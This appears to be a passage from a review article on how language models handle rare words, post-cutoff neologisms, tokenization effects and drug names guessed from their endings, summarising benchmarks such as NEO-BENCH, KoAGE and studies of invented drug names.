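A model can also score higher by relying on how frequent a name is instead of knowing about what it refers to. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2 13B. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could do fairly well at comparing their areas by always choosing the name mentioned more often. Good scores on common names may therefore partly reflect such shortcuts, which would make the gap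 in knowledge between common and rare names look larger than it is.

### How far scale has moved the threshold

Larger models recall rarer facts. In the BLOOM family, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, millions of times as many as BLOOM has, to match people on such questions. The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor forecast for newer models, whose developers have also changed the training data and methods.

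The link between a model's size and its knowledge of rare facts is nevertheless regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses questions about increasingly obscure facts to estimate undisclosed parameter counts.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a more exact account of how size moves the threshold. Suppose a model with $M$ parameters has an error on ordinary web text that falls in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$. A little extra capacity then reduces that error by an amount proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Using the capacity to store a rare fact reduces the total error more only if the fact comes up often enough, so the lowest frequency at which training will store it is

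$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

The researchers tested this with 10,000 invented biographies, mixed into web text at frequencies ranging from common to very rare. They defined the threshold as the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152 and a predicted one of 1.283. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. A theoretical paper, *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), also concludes that a model of fixed size will not learn items below some frequency, even if they occur many times in training.

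In these theories, the threshold is a share of the training text, but the BabyLM results fit that only partly. A word that occurs eight times in 100 million words has a tenth of the share of one that occurs eight times in 10 million. Yet Algayres and colleagues found that, among models of about the same size, those trained on the larger corpus did better, on average, on words with the same low count. The models trained on more text had presumably learned more about the surrounding words, which helped them learn more from each occurrence. A shortage of capacity may also matter less with such small corpora than it does in the theory.

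More text about a field does not help every fact in it equally. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which relates factual recall to model size and to the amount of research on a topic, writes the frequency of a topic's $k$-th most common fact as

$$f_k = c_0\, S^{\delta}\, k^{-\alpha_Z}, \qquad \delta < 1,$$

where $S$ measures how much literature the topic has and $\alpha_Z$ how quickly frequency falls from one fact to the next. The exponent $\delta$ is below 1 because additional papers mostly report new facts instead of repeating old ones. If the literature doubles, each existing fact becomes less than twice as common. This is an assumption of the model and the data cannot confirm it separately, but it would explain how a model can do well on a field's main ideas and badly on its specialised terms.

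Model size has a less consistent effect on how well models handle grammar with rare words. In FreqBLiMP, scores fell from common to very rare words by 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by only 1.4 for the 70B version, but the drop grew from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 1.6 for the 72B version. Gemma 4 31B had the largest drop of any model, at 2.6 points.

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small, heavily quantized models on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", and found that the models still wrote words they could no longer define. A model's use of a technical term is therefore weak evidence that it can explain the term.

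### Three causes that move together

Splitting, under-training and missing knowledge all get worse as words get rarer, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show what caused it. In FreqBLiMP, for example, sentences with common words and sentences with the rarest words average almost the same number of words (7.84 and 7.86), but the average number of tokens rises from 9.7 to 14.0.

WNLaMPro cannot separate the three causes. BERT receives "unicycle" as "un", "ic", "y" and "cle" instead of the more useful "uni" and "cycle", and Schick and Schütze attribute many of the failures to splits like this. But they also point to "salsify", a root vegetable whose name has no meaningful parts. BERT completed the sentence about it with "cocktail" and "toilet". Their remedy, attentive mimicking, gives such words new embeddings and raises the scores considerably. Because it uses both spelling and example sentences,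 the improvement does not show which cause was responsible. Rarification narrows the possible causes slightly, since BERT has plenty of information about laundry and actors and so must be failing to connect the rare word with a familiar idea.

One could also make a common word artificially rare by replacing most of its occurrences in the training text with a made-up string. Pilehvar and colleagues argue that this is a poor imitation of a rare word. The words that usually appear near it remain in the text with all their associations, and so do its other forms, such as the plural, from which a system that uses spelling can recover the meaning.

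White and Arase tried to remove the effect of splitting by comparing only sentences with nearly equal numbers of tokens. The average loss from common to very rare words grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, although they could match only a third of the sentence pairs. The number of pieces therefore does not explain the decline, but their quality still might, because two words can each be split into three pieces when only one of the splits is meaningful.

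Algayres and colleagues came closer to separating the causes in two ways. First, they checked that the training text contained the information needed to learn each rare word. They replaced the word with the nonsense word "blick" in one of its training sentences and asked a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept only the items that the larger model could solve from that single example, so the small models failed on these items because they had not learned information that was in the text. Second, they placed one training sentence in front of the test sentence, which raised accuracy on the rarest words by about five points.

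They then trained the same 125-million-parameter model on the same text with different tokenizers. The scores are percentages averaged over the tests of meaning and grammar.

| Tokenizer | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| 50,000 subwords | 73.6 | 83.5 |
| 16,000 subwords | 76.7 | 84.3 |
| Single characters | 81.8 | 85.7 |

Splitting words into smaller pieces gave better scores overall because it helped with grammar, where an ending such as "-ed" is informative even on an unfamiliar verb. Larger pieces generally did better on meaning, except for words that occurred only once in the larger corpus, on which the model with whole-word tokens did no better than chance. This agrees with the earlier evidence from translation and vocabulary cut-offs, where giving a word its own token helped only if the word occurred often enough to train the embedding.

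For large models, the clearest evidence on missing knowledge comes from further work by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again without the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of certain questions. They kept documents that mention only one of the two, so the model could still learn the names. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model was already poor at them. The amount of text about a fact therefore itself affects accuracy, although the experiment demonstrates this mainly for well-documented facts.

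In the other experiment, they gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The models no longer did worse on questions about rare facts, but slightly better, as people do. The rare names had not prevented the models from using the information, so missing knowledge is probably the main cause of failure on trivia about rare subjects. But a model can often answer such a question by finding the same name in the passage and copying a nearby phrase, which takes little understanding of the name. Following an instruction whose meaning depends on a technical term is a harder test.

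In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same facts using different names for the same subject, taken from the alternative titles that Wikipedia redirects to its articles. Pythia 12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Across 13 models, small changes in spelling seldom affected whether the answer was right, while abbreviations and other alternative names did so more often.

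For models with open training data, they counted how often the text mentions the entity under any name and how often it uses the particular name in the question. They then calculated how strongly each count was related to accuracy with the other held constant. In OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, the partial correlation was 0.132 for mentions of the entity and 0.049 for the name. With 32 billion parameters, the figures were 0.064 and 0.083. The name's frequency therefore matters even when exposure to the entity is the same, and in the largest OLMo model it mattered at least as much as that exposure, though the Pythia models show no such shift.

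All these correlations are small. The analysis had to leave out about six sevenths of the questions, including every question whose name the researchers could not find in the sampled training text, and a model is most likely to fail on those names. The analysis also does not control for how names are split into subwords, so lower accuracy on a rare name could come from an awkward split or from too little training on that name.

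## Words coined after a model's training ended

A word coined after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training text, has a training frequency of zero. Such words accumulate quickly. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. In a large collection of English news, about 27% of each month's distinct words had never occurred in the training period. Many were presumably misspellings and obscure names, but they also included "MeToo" and "Brexiteers".

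### New names, blends and new senses

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 recent English neologisms for a benchmark called NEO-BENCH. Some are new words for new things, such as "long covid". Others are blends of known parts, such as "doomscrolling", which means spending too long reading bad news online. The rest are old words with new senses, such as "ice", which drivers of electric cars use for petrol and diesel cars that take up charging spots.

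A tokenizer tends to break a new name into short pieces. Llama's tokenizer produces pieces that average 2.36 characters for the new names in NEO-BENCH, 2.98 for the blends and 3.24 for the old words with new senses. Such short pieces carry little information about what the name refers to. The pieces of a blend are usually more informative. If the tokenizer splits "doomscrolling" into "doom" and "scrolling", both embeddings are relevant, although neither contains the idea of news.

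When an existing word gains a new sense after training, the tokenizer still produces the same tokens and the model looks up the same embeddings. The model learned its embedding for "ice", for example, mostly from sentences about frozen water, so it starts from a well-trained vector for the wrong meaning when the word is used in a new sense.

This also makes new senses the hardest to notice. Zheng and colleagues put each new word into a passage and ranked it against 5,000 common words by the probability the model assigned to the passage with each word in place. New names ranked 226 places worse than the other neologisms on average, and new senses ranked 266 places better. A program that flagged improbable words would therefore catch many of the new names and miss most of the new senses. Yet models defined and translated the new senses worst of all, typically giving the old meaning.

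### One new word in a sentence

Zheng and colleagues found 1,005 neologisms by taking uncommon words from Reddit, using Google search data to pick out those that had suddenly become popular, and checking the results by hand. They took another 1,100 words and phrases from news headlines with patterns such as "What is it?", and 400 from existing collections of new words and slang. Only 217 of the total are new senses of existing words. Most collection methods can't find new senses because they look for unfamiliar strings, but search data can show a jump in interest in an old word.

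The benchmark has four tasks: translating sentences into Chinese, choosing a word to fill a gap, writing a definition, and the probability ranking described above. In a first test of translation, Zheng and colleagues took 100 English sentences that each contained a neologism and made a second version of each by replacing the neologism with a familiar word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences well, compared with 67% to 73% of the altered ones. One mistranslation turned "doomscrolling" into something like "doom rolling".

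Ignorance of the new word does not explain all of this drop. GPT-4 produced good translations for only 53% of the neologisms it had handled correctly in three other tests of its knowledge, and for 31% of those on which it had failed at least two of the tests, though there were only 13 of these. The familiar words fitted the sentence but were not synonyms of the new ones, and they presumably had standard Chinese translations. A new word often has none, so the translator has to paraphrase it.

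Models were worse at defining and translating blends than new names, even though blends have more familiar pieces. Frequency may explain this, because many of the blends were too rare to have any search data, while most of the new names had to be popular to get into the collection.

### Scoring each model by its own cutoff

The words in NEO-BENCH are mostly from 2020 to 2023, so they are no longer new to current models. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, avoid this problem by dating each word and scoring each model separately on words from before and after its own cutoff. They collected 4,271 Korean neologisms from news, social media, chat, spoken dialogue and reference works. One of them, "gapbunssa", means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. The 21 models they tested have cutoffs between September 2021 and March 2026. (Where a developer had not published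 a cutoff, they used the release date.)

The table gives average accuracy for the 13 proprietary and eight open-weight models.

| Task | Proprietary, before cutoff | Proprietary, after cutoff | Open-weight, before cutoff | Open-weight, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word from the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it with one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
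| Choose the word that fills a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

A language model from a different company judged the definitions, and only those that fully matched the reference counted as correct. The prompt allowed the models to answer "don't know", but this counted as wrong, so the scores don't show how often a model made up a meaning instead.

Even the 11.1% probably reflects guesswork more than knowledge. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the post-cutoff words whose form makes the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones.

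One example sentence adds 17 points for words from before the cutoff and 20 points for words from after it. These figures are slightly rough because only some of the words had a suitable sentence. A more direct measure uses only the words that a model had failed to define without a sentence. Given one sentence, the proprietary models correctly defined 39.8% of these words from before the cutoff and 25.8% from after it. The older words may have benefited more because the models already had partial knowledge of them.

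Newer models do better but show the same gap. GPT-5.6 sol, whose training data ends in February 2026, defined 57.5% of earlier words and 19.5% of later ones from the word alone. When it also saw the word in a sentence, it defined 70.0% and 41.5%. The word-only test included only 82 words from after the cutoff, so the 19.5% has a margin of error of about eight points.

The high scores for filling gaps are weaker evidence of understanding. The proprietary models chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they could not define. They could often choose by elimination, because Kim and colleagues used another model to check that none of the wrong options fitted the sentence. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept plausible wrong options in a similar test on Korean neologisms from the news. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5.4, scored 66%, and the average was 47%. Models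 can usually tell what sort of word belongs in a gap but have much more trouble choosing between similar new words.

### Why words from just before the cutoff are weak too

Models' accuracy on new words starts to fall well before their training cutoff. Of the words Kim and colleagues collected from the web, GPT-5.6 sol could define 69% of those from 2020 but only 42% of those from 2025, all of which predate its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 58% to 26% over the same period, although its cutoff is January 2026.

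The most likely reason for the decline is that new words take time to spread. In the researchers' own corpus, words coined in the year before a model's cutoff appeared in a median of six documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old at the cutoff. A word coined shortly before the cutoff is therefore rare in the training text, even if it is common a year later. The number of documents does not explain the whole decline, however. Among words with the same number of mentions, accuracy still rose by 3.5 points for each year of age. This could be because the corpus is only a rough guide to the models' training text.

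Kim and colleagues also report that five models could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. Some other models scored far lower, such as Solar Pro 4 with 1.1%. A cutoff year includes words coined after the cutoff itself. Gemini 3 Flash has a cutoff in January 2025, so its 30% for 2025 mostly reflects words it could not have seen. GPT-5 is a better example because its cutoff is late in the year, in September 2024. It defined 29.9% of the words from 2024, compared with 51.2% of all words from before its cutoff and 21.2% of those from after it.

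A model's vocabulary is therefore less up to date than its published cutoff date suggests. The model may not know a term that appeared in the last year or two before the cutoff.

### COVID-19 and encoders trained before 2020

The name "COVID-19" dates from February 2020, more than a year after Google released BERT. In *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions*, McCreery, Katariya and colleagues (2020) describe a healthcare company's use of a BERT model to match patients' questions about the disease to published answers. They had already trained the model further on medical questions, but it gave "unexpected results" on questions about COVID-19. They attributed this to the lack of any text about the coronavirus in its training data and the absence of terms such as "coronavirus" and "COVID" from its vocabulary. They replaced both terms with "disease", so that "How can I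 protect myself from COVID-19?" became "How can I protect myself from the disease?"

The substitution was safe only because every question on the service was about the same disease. McCreery and colleagues did not measure how much the substitution helped, or which of the two causes mattered more. The lack of training text was probably the bigger problem, because BERT handles many other words reasonably well after splitting them into pieces.

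A set of small generative models gives clearer evidence that the training text makes the difference. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only text available by the end of that year. The models have the same design and performed about equally well on general benchmarks. The models from before the pandemic gave "COVID-19" a very low probability, and the later ones gave it a much higher probability.

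Developers soon trained BERT further on text about the pandemic. In *Mining Coronavirus (COVID-19) Posts in Social Media*, Karisani and Karisani (2020) tested whether this helped BERT find tweets that reported infections. All versions of the model first learned the task from about 6,000 labelled tweets. The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
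| BERT | 0.645 |
| BERT, further trained on 35 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 | 0.666 |
| BERT, further trained on coronavirus tweets from early 2020 | 0.676 |

Training on tweets written before the disease existed produced about two thirds of the improvement, so much of it must have come from learning how people write on Twitter. Training on the coronavirus tweets produced slightly better results in less than a tenth of the steps, which suggests that their subject matter also helped. But the extra gain is only 0.010, and Karisani and Karisani do not report how much the scores varied between runs.

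Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020), in *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, further trained the larger version of BERT on 22.5 million tweets about the pandemic. Its score for distinguishing personal stories about COVID-19 from news rose from 0.931 to 0.949, though the test tweets came from the same collection as the further training, which may have helped a little. The score rose more, from 0.824 to 0.869, on tweets about vaccines from 2011 to 2016, which can't have mentioned COVID-19. Much of the benefit therefore didn't come from learning the new name.

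These results suggest that an encoder could often perform its task without having learned what "COVID-19" means. Separating personal stories from news depends mainly on other words in the tweet, and BERT scored 0.931 before any extra training on the pandemic. Matching a patient's question to the right answer depends much more on the name of the disease, but no one published a measurement for that task.

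Further training of this kind usually leaves the tokenizer alone. *BioBERT* (2019), which presents a biomedical version of BERT, justifies this by arguing that the existing subwords can represent any new word and that training can adapt them to the new field. *Inexpensive Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2020) instead proposes giving the new word its own vector.

### Learning a word from one use in the prompt

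When a prompt contains a new word, the attention layers can add information from the surrounding words to that word's representation. The model's weights, including the embedding table, do not change, so the model has to work out the meaning again in the next conversation.

Lazaridou and colleagues measured part of this effect on 287 words that were common in their test articles but rare or absent in the training text. At a word's first occurrence in an article, the model's perplexity was 695. At the second occurrence, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's memory and 2,719 if it was not. Updating the model's parameters as it read the articles reduced the 2,719 only to 1,430. Having the first occurrence in memory helped much more, but this shows only that the model could copy the word, which it can do without understanding it.

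Definitions are a better test. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 on 1,058 Chinese neologisms that all three had failed to define. The models correctly defined 37% to 50% of the words when given one example sentence, and 53% to 67% when given three. These scores are higher than the 25.8% for post-cutoff words in KoAGE, but the example sentences were probably easier, because a language model wrote them from the definitions, while KoAGE's came from real texts. Many of the Chinese words were also older than the models' cutoffs.

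Real sentences often give few clues because their writers expect readers to know the word. "The clinic switched three patients to it in May" suggests that "it" is a treatment but doesn't show what it treats. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this problem with the 801 technical terms in their collection. An example sentence raised average accuracy in naming a term's specialist field from 42.9% to 50.9%. Accuracy in naming the broader meaning category of all 1,785 words rose more, from 37.0% to 50.7%. When the sentence lacks the necessary information, the model needs another source, such as web search. GPT-5.6 sol defined 70% of a set of post-cutoff words in KoAGE with web search, compared with 42% from one sentence.

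Context can also fail to reveal a word's new sense when the old sense fits the sentence. When the old sense is clearly out of place, models are good at spotting the new one, evidently even without knowing what it means. Zhao and colleagues showed models four sentences containing the same word, three with its standard meaning and one with a new meaning. The Chinese for "fish farming", for instance, can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 picked the sentence with the new meaning 96% of the time, although it could define only 55% of the new senses from the word alone. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, picked correctly 91% of the time and could define only 19%.

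This test makes the task easier because the prompt reveals that one of the sentences uses a new sense, and the other three provide a contrast. A model has neither clue in ordinary use. "Ice was blocking both chargers when I arrived" makes sense as a sentence about frozen water, so nothing in it signals another meaning. The literal translations in NEO-BENCH show that models do mistakenly choose the familiar meaning, even with a whole sentence as context. It is unclear how common this mistake is for senses that appeared after a model's cutoff, since new senses are so hard to date that KoAGE and KoNeoBench both leave them out.

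## Guessing what a term means from the parts of its name

The parts of a new word can partly make up for missing training text, as the more transparent Korean neologisms showed. Technical fields offer many such clues because specialists coin terms from standard parts. Pharmacology is especially systematic. In the World Health Organization's naming system for generic drugs, a shared ending usually marks a class, so a doctor who meets an unfamiliar name ending in "-cillin" can guess that it is an antibiotic related to penicillin, but may still be wrong about the specific drug. Brand names such as Advil lack these endings. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when brand and generic names are swapped in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*.

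### Derived words in BERT

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) argued in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* that BERT either has stored the meaning of a derived word or has to compute it from the word's pieces. "Realize" has its own token, so its embedding can hold the meaning. "Mobilize" is split into "mob", "ili" and "ze", but it occurs 6,904 times in English Wikipedia, which is often enough for BERT's layers to learn what that sequence means. "Templatize" never occurs there, so BERT has to compute its meaning from "te", "mp", "lat" and "ize" alone.

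If this is right, better splits should help mainly with rare words. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by cutting words between their meaningful parts, using only tokens that BERT already had. BERT's own tokenizer starts "superbizarre" with "superb", while the new splits separate "super" from "bizarre". They then trained BERT with each kind of split to classify single words by where they mostly occur: in favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews, in physics or computer science papers, and in entertainment or discussion forums on Reddit. The scores combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

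| Source of the words | BERT's own splits | Splits between meaningful parts | Stem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 62.4 | 63.9 | 57.3 |
| Scientific papers | 70.0 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| Reddit | 66.4 | 70.1 | 68.4 |

The gains look small, but people got only 71% to 78% of a sample right, so there was little room above BERT's scores. The better splits helped with words that occurred up to 500 times in the collections. Above that, BERT's own splits did as well or better. Busigin and Pinter likewise found that a model can do worse with a linguist's split of a familiar word, since what it has learned about the word is tied to the usual pieces.

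BERT also received each word here without a surrounding sentence, and the split probably matters most when that context is missing. That may be why the gains were clearer than in the biomedical tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues.

Prefixes caused the most trouble. BERT's tokenizer broke up the stem in about 90% of words with a prefix and about half of those with a suffix. It split "overseasoned" into "overseas" and "oned", and BERT gave the correct class, "unfavourable", an average probability of 0.22. When the word was split into "over" and "seasoned" instead, the average probability was 0.96.

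### Analogy with remembered words

A model that uses the parts of a new word could be applying a rule, such as "names in -cillin are antibiotics", or comparing the word with similar ones it has memorized. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two using English nouns in "-ity" and "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

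The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings and recorded which noun GPT-J found more probable. They compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs fitted to GPT-J's training text. One derives rules, while the other stores examples and follows the ones most similar to the new word. Each program had two versions, one that counts every distinct word once and one that counts every occurrence.

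The invented adjective "pepulative" shows the difference between applying a rule and comparing examples. Among real adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so a rule favours "pepulativity". But "pepulative" closely resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text against 26 for "manipulativity". The program that compares examples and counts every occurrence chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

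For adjectives in "-ous", that program matched 70% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 66% for the better of the two rule-based versions. For "-ive", its lead was smaller (69% against 66%) and not statistically significant. Real words provide stronger evidence, because a rule would treat common and rare ones alike. GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even when they were formed from adjectives in "-ish", where "-ness" is practically the only option.

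People seem to generalise differently. The majority choices of 22 native speakers best matched those of the program that compares examples but counts each word only once (76% agreement for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous"). GPT-J agreed with the speakers on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on 44% and 40%, while random guessing would give 50%. If models treat technical terms in the same way, their guesses about a rare term will lean towards the most common related terms. However, the experiment tested only the form of words, not their meaning.

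Hofmann and colleagues also found that people rate rare words with recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than other rare words, but GPT-J gives them a slightly lower probability. I would not conclude from this that GPT-J ignores the parts.

A language model should give higher probabilities to words that people use more often, and the words with recognisable parts were slightly rarer.

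### Invented drug names

Drug names can be used to test whether a model guesses a term's meaning from its parts. *What's in a Name?*, the source of the patching result mentioned earlier, starts from the American Medical Association's list of 655 name parts, mostly endings, each with a definition of its class and an example. For nearly every entry, the researchers assembled three names: a real one ("ampicillin"), a nonsense stem with the real ending ("dimicillin"), and a name that is entirely nonsense ("dimiglimto"). They searched Google to check that no drug had the invented names.

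They tested ten models on the names with two kinds of question. A multiple-choice question asked what the drug is and offered the definition that fits the name's ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". An open question asked whether the drug is effective for a condition that the real drug treats. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the answer treated the drug as real, and it agreed with human annotators in 92.3% of 300 cases.

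The ten models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and six models with about four to seven billion parameters, three of them trained for medicine. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. The models chose the matching definition, or discussed the drug as real, more often when a nonsense stem had a real ending than when the whole name was nonsense. They could mistake even "tablecillin" for a drug. In the multiple-choice task, the larger models chose the definition matching the ending more often than the seven-billion-parameter ones, presumably because they had learned more endings.

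Medical training did not make models more careful. On the open questions, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, two medical versions of Qwen2.5 7B, often accepted real, fictitious and nonsense names. The ending of "dimiglimto" cannot explain why they accepted it. The question presupposes that the drug exists, and these models seem to have accepted that premise.

### How much of the answer comes from the ending

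A correct answer about a real drug could come from knowledge of that drug or from its ending. To separate the two, *What's in a Name?* replaces the stem, the ending or both with nonsense and compares the model's probabilities. Let $p_{RR}$ be the probability of the right definition under the real name. With a nonsense stem and the real ending it is $p_{NR}$, with the real stem and a nonsense ending $p_{RN}$, and with nonsense for both $p_{NN}$. (For the open questions, the researchers used the probability of "Yes".) Three scores divide up the total difference between the real name and nonsense:

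$$\text{affix} = \frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}, \qquad \text{stem} = \frac{p_{RN}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}},$$

$$\text{holistic} = \frac{p_{RR}-p_{NR}-p_{RN}+p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}.$$

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, in the order above. The real name raises the probability by 0.80 compared with nonsense. The ending alone raises it by 0.60, so the affix score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The stem alone raises it by 0.10, so the stem score is 0.125. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the right stem and ending occur together, so the holistic score is also 0.125. The three scores always add up to 1.

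The researchers averaged each score over ten sets of nonsense parts, then classified each of 653 real drugs by its highest score, provided that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest. They classified a drug as having no signal if its real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1.

| Model and task | Whole name | Ending | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
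| OLMo 3 7B, multiple choice | 115 | 120 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo 3 7B, open question | 172 | 80 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 157 | 206 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open question | 187 | 110 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3 7B, multiple choice | 152 | 204 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3 7B, open question | 97 | 39 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

In the multiple-choice task, OLMo treated 384 of the 653 drugs much like nonsense and recognised another 120 mainly by their endings. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes the drugs without a signal as ones the model showed no real sign of knowing. That description fits the multiple-choice results, where OLMo's written answers were right for only 20.6% of these drugs, compared with 74.2% of those it recognised by the ending and 76.3% of those it recognised by the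 whole name. It is less reliable for the open questions, where Meditron3 has 474 drugs without a signal largely because it answers yes to almost any name.

Of the 653 names, 410 occur at least a thousand times in OLMo's training text and 243 occur less often, so at least 141 of these 384 drugs are in the more common group. A thousand mentions were evidently not always enough for a model of this size to pass the test.

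Endings mattered more for rarer drugs in the multiple-choice task, where the correlation between a drug's frequency and its affix score was −0.21. The holistic score rose with frequency (correlation 0.17). Both correlations are weak and exclude drugs without a signal. On the open questions, frequency was not significantly related to the affix score, and stems mattered more for rarer drugs instead.

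The researchers found no significant association between how the tokenizer split a drug name and the affix score, which measures which part of the name a model relies on. They tested how far the tokenizer's cuts lay from the boundary between stem and ending, and how many tokens it produced compared with the ideal split. Neither measure was significant for any of the three models in either task. This is evidence against a purely tokenizer-based explanation of the shortcut, in which a clean cut before "-cillin" would make the ending easier to recognise. It fits the evidence that early layers can assemble familiar strings from awkward pieces, since a standard ending is familiar even in a rare name. Poor splits could still make it harder to learn about an individual drug, because the affix score does not measure how much a model knows.

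### Where the ending takes effect

The patching experiments used 168 sets of names. The effect of a real ending appeared first at the last piece of the name and, in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Vectors from a run in which only the stem was real had much less effect. For drugs that OLMo recognised by their endings, vectors from a fictitious name with the right ending had nearly as much effect as those from the real name.

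The researchers then searched OLMo's layers and found a single direction in layer 8 that controls whether the model relies on the ending. Moving the vectors one way along this direction shifted 76% of confident "non-existent drug" answers towards the definition that fits the ending, and moving them the other way shifted 84% of confident definitions towards "non-existent drug". Moving them along a random direction had almost no effect.

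OLMo seems to have learned the endings first. In copies saved at different stages of training, its preference for the right class appeared earlier for drugs it recognised by the ending than for drugs it recognised by the whole name. A likely reason is that text about any drug in a class can help the model learn the ending, whereas only text about one drug can teach it what is particular to that drug.

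### Chinese medicines and Pokémon

Outside such a naming system, the parts of a name may be no guide to the facts. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, and Saiga Horn Capsules contain nine ingredients besides saiga horn. BianCang, a model trained for Chinese medicine, listed only the horn for the capsules.

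Li and colleagues give examples of this literal reading but do not count how often it happened, so their claim that models rely primarily on names goes further than their evidence. The models also sometimes seem to guess from what medicines of this kind usually contain, and for this the paper does give a count. Liquorice is an ingredient of 55 of the 220 medicines, but BianCang included it in 153 of its answers. Xinnaojian Tablets consist only of tea leaves, but HuatuoGPT2, another medical model, listed ten other ingredients and then denied that the tablets were made of tea.

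In a second test, Li and colleagues asked the models whether a list of ingredients was correct. In half the lists, half the ingredients were wrong. Four of the eight models answered yes every time, scoring 50%. Giving one of these four, a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B, the ten most relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia raised its score to 82%, which suggests that missing knowledge was a major cause of the errors. Even then, it accepted 39 of the 110 wrong lists. The models were GPT-3.5 and others with seven or eight billion parameters, and current ones may well do better.

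*Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models can recognise fabricated medications. *What's in a Name?* reports that models mistook the names of Pokémon, creatures from the Japanese games, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. Pokémon names do not come from the drug-naming system, so the list is a more likely cause of the mistake than the parts of the names. Meditron3's acceptance of "dimiglimto" looks like the same kind of error.

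### When the guess is sound

A standard ending in a drug's name supports a guess about what the drugs in its class have in common. Ai2 agrees, and says the problem arises when this generalisation replaces knowledge of the particular drug. OLMo made this mistake with seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. Names ending in "-ciclib" belong to drugs that block a family of enzymes involved in cell division, and OLMo correctly placed seliciclib among them. But it then went beyond what the ending could support, attributing the targets, trials and benefits of other "-ciclib" drugs to seliciclib and recommending it for some advanced breast cancers.

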